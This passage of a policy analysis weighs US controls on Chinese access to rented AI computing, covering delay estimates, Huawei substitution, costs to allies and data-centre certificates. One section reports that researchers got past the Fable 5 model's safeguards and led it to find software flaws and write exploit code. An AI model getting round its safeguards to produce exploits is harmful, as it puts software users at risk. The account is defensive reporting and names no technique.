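In ChinaTalk's model, stopping half of China's rented computing would delay its frontier computing by about five or six months by the end of 2028. The delay to its AI models would probably be shorter, since Chinese developers can learn from American releases and distil or steal American models. If a fairly strict rule added three months, a lag of six or seven months behind American models would become nine or ten, but the extra time would help only if somebody used it.

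Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, examines a wider crackdown in which the US restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200. The US would then have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer with half the computing power would reach the same result about seven and a half months later. That delay is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for strict enforcement, although the two analyses measure different things.

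These months are probably most valuable in cybersecurity. If an American developer trains a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, it could give defenders the model first, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. People who find flaws typically give the software's maker 90 days to fix them before publishing, so a six-month lead covers two such periods. But Lohn points out that installing the fixes is the hard part, because some systems can't easily shut down, and that AI is helping attackers work out a flaw from the published fix more quickly. A hospital that takes a year to update its machines would still be vulnerable when the six months ended.

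Denial can also keep China from using AI at scale. A company without enough chips can't serve hundreds of millions of users or run thousands of research experiments at once, even if it has an excellent model. This effect lasts as long as the shortage does and doesn't depend on keeping any skill secret.

The case for delay is weaker for a dangerous skill that takes only a few chips to use, such as helping to design a pathogen. The skill will spread as soon as an open-weight model has it. A government could use the time to improve vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but a few months is not long for either. Delay has almost no effect on uses for which older models are good enough, such as searching camera footage.

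The largest disagreement is about AI that can do AI research. Rhodium describes one camp, which includes Anthropic, that thinks models may soon build their own successors and give the leader a decisive advantage, so a lead of a few months could matter enormously. This camp adds that American developers can slow down for safety only if China does too. The other camp, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expects research automation to be another step in ordinary progress. If it is right, a three-month delay in 2028 would give the leader a modest commercial advantage that would soon disappear.

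Delay therefore has value, but a government should say what it will do with the time. If a know-your-cloud requirement gives American developers three extra months and they use them to race one another, it is hard to defend as a security measure.

### Whether denial speeds up Chinese substitutes

Huang and others argue that tighter controls will push China to build its own chips sooner, and that the US would do better to keep China dependent on American computing. Some Chinese developers are already turning to domestic suppliers. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on training systems, according to VOA, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes a Huawei system that joins 8,192 chips to make up for each chip's weakness. The system is expensive but viable for training models.

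Feith replies that China also built dominant industries in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where the US had no comparable controls. This shows that Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway, but controls could still add to that effort, because a developer that can rent Blackwell chips in Johor has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software unless it loses that access.

The Institute for Progress replies more convincingly that Huawei can't meet domestic demand even at peak production. Total supply for 2026 is at most 3.5 million chips, including about a million made overseas, and demand is well over 5 million. Chinese buyers would take every Huawei chip as well as any American chips they could get, so American supply adds to China's total without replacing domestic output. While memory and manufacturing are the bottleneck, extra customers can't do much to raise Huawei's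 output quickly, though they may still give it money and engineering experience that help it later.

Rhodium's scenarios allow a rough test of the argument. They give these ratios of American to Chinese computing power:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through large US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
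| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Suppose Huang is completely right that strict controls make China's industry grow quickly and a looser policy would have kept it small. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under either policy, and strict controls would have given the US a larger lead before 2030. Critics can fairly add that China would be independent by 2030 and beyond the reach of later controls. But on these numbers, denial is a mistake only if substitution is very strong and matters mostly after 2030.

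Much depends on whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out.

### Data that would show an effect

Nobody has a reliable count of China's computing power. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with confidence only to within a factor of ten. The main unknowns were remote access and smuggling. The article argues that the US government should require customer checks even if it doesn't want to block anyone, because it can't otherwise know whether its controls work. A register of large rentals would help, especially if BIS published totals every quarter, along with the number of licences it granted and refused.

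Prices offer some evidence in the meantime. A rack of B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in the month before the Financial Times' report. If the rule reduces supply, that premium should rise and rents in Johor should fall. Bloomberg has already reported spare capacity in the region. But Nvidia had begun restricting Chinese rentals before the rule, so prices alone can't separate the rule's effect from that of Nvidia's restrictions. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* describes traders stockpiling chips in early November, which would also distort prices for a while.

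We should learn more by comparing companies. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas chips than developers that mix Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If the rule works, those two should slow down most. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. At that pace, its next one would be due around January 2027, but a person familiar with the company expects it around the middle of that year.

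Better defences against distillation could also cause delays. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that these defences mostly affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on remote access affect the large training runs behind flagship models. A company that keeps updating an old model but can't finish a new one is probably short of chips. If developers that rent few chips abroad also release their flagship models late, that would point to some other cause.

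Developers would be the best source of data on hosted models and theft of weights. They could report how many fraudulent accounts they close, how long each one stayed open and how many break-ins reach a server holding weights. More closures might mean better detection or more abuse, so a regulator would also want to try opening test accounts and count how many pass the developers' checks.

The table lists a verdict on each route as of early December 2026, assuming a law already required the site certificate.

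| Route | Customer check | Location and workload check | Site certificate | Verdict and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Strong for large rentals, weak for small ones | Moderate, mainly to police the recommender exemption | None | Largely closed abroad if BIS enforces the rule, but open in the US. Good evidence of scale, early signs of effect |
| Steal weights | Weak | Moderate, if keys work only on listed machines | Strong at covered sites | Harder, but open wherever a weaker copy exists. Little public evidence |
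| Use a hosted account | None, unless developers check their users | None | None | Open. Several documented cases, mostly from Anthropic |
| Distil a hosted model | Weak, because the training can fit under the threshold | Weak | None | Open, though developers' defences are narrowing it. Detailed but disputed evidence |
| Download an open-weight model | None on the download, some on running it at scale | None | None | Open, with a lag of roughly half a year |
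| Buy permitted chips | Weak | Weak | None | Partly open, depending on licences and on Beijing |
| Smuggle chips | Moderate | Strong for new chips, if nobody can fake the signals | None | Narrower for new chips, but past shipments remain in use. Good evidence of scale |
| Make chips | None | None | None | Open, but limited by memory and manufacturing until at least 2027 |

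## Weighing the costs to customers, allies and competition

Most of the companies that a know-your-cloud requirement would burden have nothing to do with Chinese AI. The Malaysian neocloud would pay for checks and building work even if all its tenants were local, and the US developer would have fewer places to run its model. A bank in Kuala Lumpur would have more forms to fill in and depend more on decisions made in Washington.

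### Who pays

Tan expects cloud providers to do most of the vetting of users, partly because BIS is already stretched by checking hardware exports. He thinks this would raise providers' costs and reduce their revenue, but doesn't estimate by how much.

Lost rent probably costs the neocloud more than paperwork does. Suppose it has to turn away a Beijing firm that wants 1,000 H100s. At $5 per chip-hour, the 2023 price that Heim and Egan used, it loses about $44 million a year. Even at $2 it loses $17.5 million a year, which would pay for a large compliance department. The neocloud may find another tenant, but Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. A provider that borrowed to build a hall for one of them still has to repay the loan if BIS refuses a licence.

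The developer's service would get slower if the nearest certified site were far away. Virginia is about 15,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 150 milliseconds for the round trip through fibre. Chatbot users would hardly notice that delay in an answer that takes several seconds to write, but an AI agent that goes back and forth 100 times between the model and a customer's computer would take at least 15 seconds longer. A shortage of certified chips would do more harm, because the developer couldn't use spare chips at uncertified sites when demand rose.

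Some of the costs fall on companies that never rent chips, because China can retaliate against US restrictions. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, though Tan notes that US tariffs also contributed. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China could retaliate again, since it makes 93% of the world's magnets, including those used in American weapons.

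The US government might also lose intelligence if Chinese developers can no longer rent from American cloud providers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect intelligence from those providers on foreigners abroad, so Chinese developers that rent from them may reveal something about their work. Tan leaves open how valuable this information is. The possible loss is a reason to monitor some Chinese customers instead of cutting them off, but it applies much less to a Malaysian provider than to an American one.

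### Whether controls drive allies away

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, has drawn the sharpest version of this objection. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026), an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, argues that AI is a contest of scale. He says countries are choosing their suppliers now, and "good enough" Chinese technology could win them over if American companies are slower or less reliable. He compares this to Huawei's success in mobile networks, where low prices and state-backed loans got its equipment installed, and replacing it later became too expensive.

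The Blaze Media opinion column *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) adds that friendly countries will build their own systems if they think Washington can suddenly cut them off. It accepts that renting is a loophole, but objects to the breadth of the House bill and to rules so vague that companies can't tell what they may do.

Glueck claims that the bill would shut American AI infrastructure out of 30 to 45% of the world market. He gives no source or calculation, and Oracle sells the services the bill would regulate. The figure also seems to depend on his reading that the bill bans every kind of cloud service for all Chinese customers and for any other customer that employs a Chinese national.

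The bill's supporters describe a much narrower measure. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, says the bill covers remote access to controlled technology that adversaries are already barred from buying. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the House version only gives BIS the power to regulate. A German company's ordinary web hosting would therefore be at risk only if BIS later wrote a very broad rule. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that favours the bill, says the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

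The sponsors mainly reply that the present law is inconsistent. Mike Lawler, who introduced the House bill, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls, according to Tan. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argues that BIS has no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model remotely on chips under US jurisdiction. BIS has since claimed part of that authority through the November rule, but not for data centres in the United States. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, answers the argument about market share more directly, arguing that the United States should export computing power widely, "just not to China".

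Chinese suppliers have few chips to export, as Tan acknowledges, so a Malaysian data centre that wanted to switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips couldn't easily do so this year. It might be able to in several years, and a buyer that expects this has a reason to prepare. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's market for shared data centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so the losses from such switching could become significant.

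There is more evidence that allies want systems of their own. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many countries now insist on full control over how a cloud operates, and in some cases on majority local ownership. Controls on AI are only one cause. Europeans were already worried about American surveillance and the size of American cloud companies.

Subsidies could keep some buyers. Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026) describes a Senate bill with a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology. The fund is small compared with the more than $21 billion that large American cloud companies are investing in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A German carmaker that passes its customer check in a week has little reason to switch supplier anyway. It would worry more about losing a service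 its factories depend on.

### When Fable 5 went dark

That happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. On 9 June the company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

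The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit, and that recalling models for such findings would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if weaker models remained available and could do the same thing, suspending these two can't have protected anyone from that technique.

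Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days without service.

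Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

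The order concerned people using a hosted model, so neither a cloud provider's customer check nor a site certificate would have prevented it. But a know-your-cloud regulator could easily repeat the order's mistake. If a rule depends on a fact companies haven't collected, and gives them no time to collect it, they can only comply by shutting everyone out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Checking the nationality of a billion chatbot users would be far more intrusive than checking who owns a company that rents 1,000 chips.

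Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes this from the "long arm", the power to make an American provider hand over data it holds abroad. A European government might, for example, address the first with a backup supplier and the second with encryption.

A site rule could strengthen the kill switch. If the weights in a Munich data centre unlock only when a service in the United States releases a key, an order to that service could stop the model in Munich. Checks on the chips raise similar worries. TechNet, an American technology industry group, warns that foreign governments may see remote verification as a threat to their control over data. A chip that reports only its identity and response time needn't reveal any customer's data, but the US government would have to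 let allies examine the software to convince them of this.

Allies could reasonably ask the US government to promise in writing that, except in an emergency, it will give notice and hear an appeal before it withdraws a key. A determined president could still break that promise, but cutting off an ally without notice would at least breach an agreement.

### Should trust depend on where a data centre is?

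In the Atlantic Council paper *Cloudbusting*, Brackett (2025) argues that governments should judge a cloud by security they can verify, for which location is "at best a proxy". A flaw that lets a tenant break out of its container works the same way in Paris and Singapore, and a rule that splits a cloud along national borders makes it harder for security staff to follow an attacker from one country to another.

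Her best example is about where staff are located. The US Defense Department restricted who could work on its cloud systems. Microsoft responded by having people with security clearances supervise engineers elsewhere, some of them in China. According to ProPublica's investigation, which Brackett cites, the supervisors often lacked the expertise to judge what the engineers were doing. The arrangement satisfied a rule about clearances but left the systems exposed to the people the rule was supposed to keep out. Microsoft has reportedly ended it for the department.

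Zhang (2026), in *From Sovereignty to Control*, similarly concludes that in Canada's cloud policy, who can get into a system, and under what conditions, matters more than where the servers are or who owns them.

Brackett is writing about governments that want to keep their citizens' or agencies' data at home. An AI developer has more reason to care who can physically reach the machines and whether the host government could seize them, because it can't recall a stolen copy of its model weights. Attestation alone isn't enough, since Brackett herself says the necessary hardware and software were not yet widely available or cost-effective.

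These reasons justify inspecting each site but not listing countries as good or bad. A Malaysian data centre that has withstood a serious test attack is safer for weights than an untested one in Virginia. Brackett's argument therefore supports a certificate based on tests and counts against parts of the November rule. For example, the rule exempts American companies from the five-country licence regardless of how secure their data centres are.

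She also criticises judging companies by nationality because it encourages them to use proxies and complicated legal structures. Customer checks have to consider nationality to some extent, since the regime is meant to identify companies that answer to Beijing. But an assessor certifying a data centre can test the building regardless of who owns it, and then consider separately what the owner or host government could force its staff to do.

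Her paper also warns the certificate's supporters that moving encryption keys away from the cloud provider adds another company that customers have to trust. Attackers target companies in that position, such as Okta, which manages logins for other companies. They have attacked Okta repeatedly and once breached its customer support system. If a separate key service controls access to the weights, it needs at least as strict a certificate as the data centre.

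### Large providers and large targets

Many security costs are much the same for a small site as for a large one. The SL5 draft would require two authorised people to be present at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, once holidays and sickness are included, so this rule alone would require ten. If each costs $100,000 a year, the total is $1 million a year, or $500 per chip at a site with 2,000 chips and $20 per chip at a site with 50,000.

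The neocloud could afford $500, which is about 1% of a year's rent at $5 an hour. But it would also have to pay for test attacks, shielding and assessors. If fixed costs came to $20 million a year, they would equal almost a quarter of the small site's rent and about 1% of the large one's. These amounts are only illustrative, but they suggest that a demanding certificate would push covered models towards the biggest providers.

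France's experience suggests what could happen. Its SecNumCloud certificate restricts foreign ownership, so American companies found French partners, Google with Thales and Microsoft with Orange and Capgemini. The rule brought French companies into the business, but the technology still came from the American ones.

Competition among AI clouds is already weaker than one would expect from the number of companies. Brackett reports that Microsoft provided 62% of the neocloud CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and its rival Lambda. A regulator could avoid making this worse by certifying a single data hall instead of a whole company. It could also set an assessment fee that rises with the number of chips, so that small providers pay less.

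Concentrating AI systems at fewer sites would also make them easier to attack physically. Drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. An adversary that can't steal a model may try to destroy the machines that run it instead.

Running a model at fewer sites protects it better against spies but makes the service less reliable. Suppose a developer runs a model at ten equal sites, each 80% busy. If a strike destroys one, the other nine can take over its work at 89% of their capacity. With only three sites, the remaining two would need to run at 120%, so about one request in six would fail. But if each site has the 2% yearly risk of theft used earlier, the total yearly risk is about 6% for three sites and 18% for ten.

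Reserve sites could ease this conflict. The developer could keep encrypted weights at several more certified data centres, with little extra risk of theft, and release the key only after losing an active site. It would still have to pay for idle chips, or rent them out on condition that it could take them back in an emergency.

Governments should avoid location rules that would stop developers from moving AI systems abroad in an emergency. Before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine suspended its requirement to keep government data in the country and moved essential data abroad, where Russian missiles couldn't easily reach it. Estonia keeps a reserve copy of its government systems in Luxembourg. A US developer running its systems in Malaysia might need the same freedom to move them to Japan within hours, which would require certifying the Japanese site well before any attack.

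### Narrower designs

The simplest way to cut the cost is to cover less.

| Design | Who pays less | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certified sites only for the most capable models | Most developers and providers | Older models that are still good enough for many attacks |
| Licences only for clusters big enough to train a frontier model | Nearly all customers | Inference, distillation and most training |
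| Voluntary reports of suspicious customers | Providers | Customers whose provider prefers the rent |
| Acceptance of allies' certificates | Providers in several countries | Weak assessments abroad |
| Security levels that rise by stages | Small and existing sites | State hackers, until the later stages |

Tan suggests starting customer checks with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing renters above a certain size, and examining licences only for clusters that exceed what frontier training needs. This would spare almost everyone, including the companies that worry BIS most. On the assumptions used earlier, training a model like Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 165,000 H100s, while Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are equivalent to only about 34,000. BIS's lower threshold therefore serves a purpose, although it requires more customers to answer questions.

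The Cloud Security Act is lighter still, since it would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in June, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer says it would give companies the legal clarity to report. That would help an honest provider that fears a lawsuit from its customer, but a provider that gets half its revenue from one suspicious tenant would probably stay silent.

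Narrowing works better for the site certificate. The Blaze Media column argues that the case for a licence is stronger the more lasting capability a transaction transfers. Sending someone a frontier model's weights transfers far more than giving them an account with a monitored chatbot. On that principle, only a few models would need certified sites, and their developers are among the companies best able to pay. A model could also stop needing a certified site once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. If open models stay about half a year behind, certified space would regularly free up for newer models.

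If countries recognised their allies' certificates, a provider would not have to pay for several assessments of the same building. The column proposes privileged access for NATO members and partners such as Japan and South Korea if they meet strong standards on security and diversion. Allies would first have to align their standards. Brackett notes that South Korea's certificate for government clouds requires national encryption methods that few others use, and that several EU members have resisted putting ownership and location rules like France's into a common European certificate. An agreement limited to protecting model weights might be easier to reach, because no country has an established national scheme to defend.

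Allies would need to keep the site certificate separate from the customer check, because a data centre that Japan certified as very secure could still rent thousands of chips to Tencent. Malaysia, which isn't on the column's list, would also need a way to qualify, or the agreement would become another list of favoured countries.

Phasing in the security levels would help existing data centres most. Updating software and checking staff can begin within months, but adding shielding or rebuilding an entrance may mean closing a hall that tenants have booked for years. A regulator could apply the structural rules to new halls first and give older ones until their main contracts expire to comply. The older halls could meanwhile run models the rules don't cover, so the neocloud would keep most of its income while it rebuilt.
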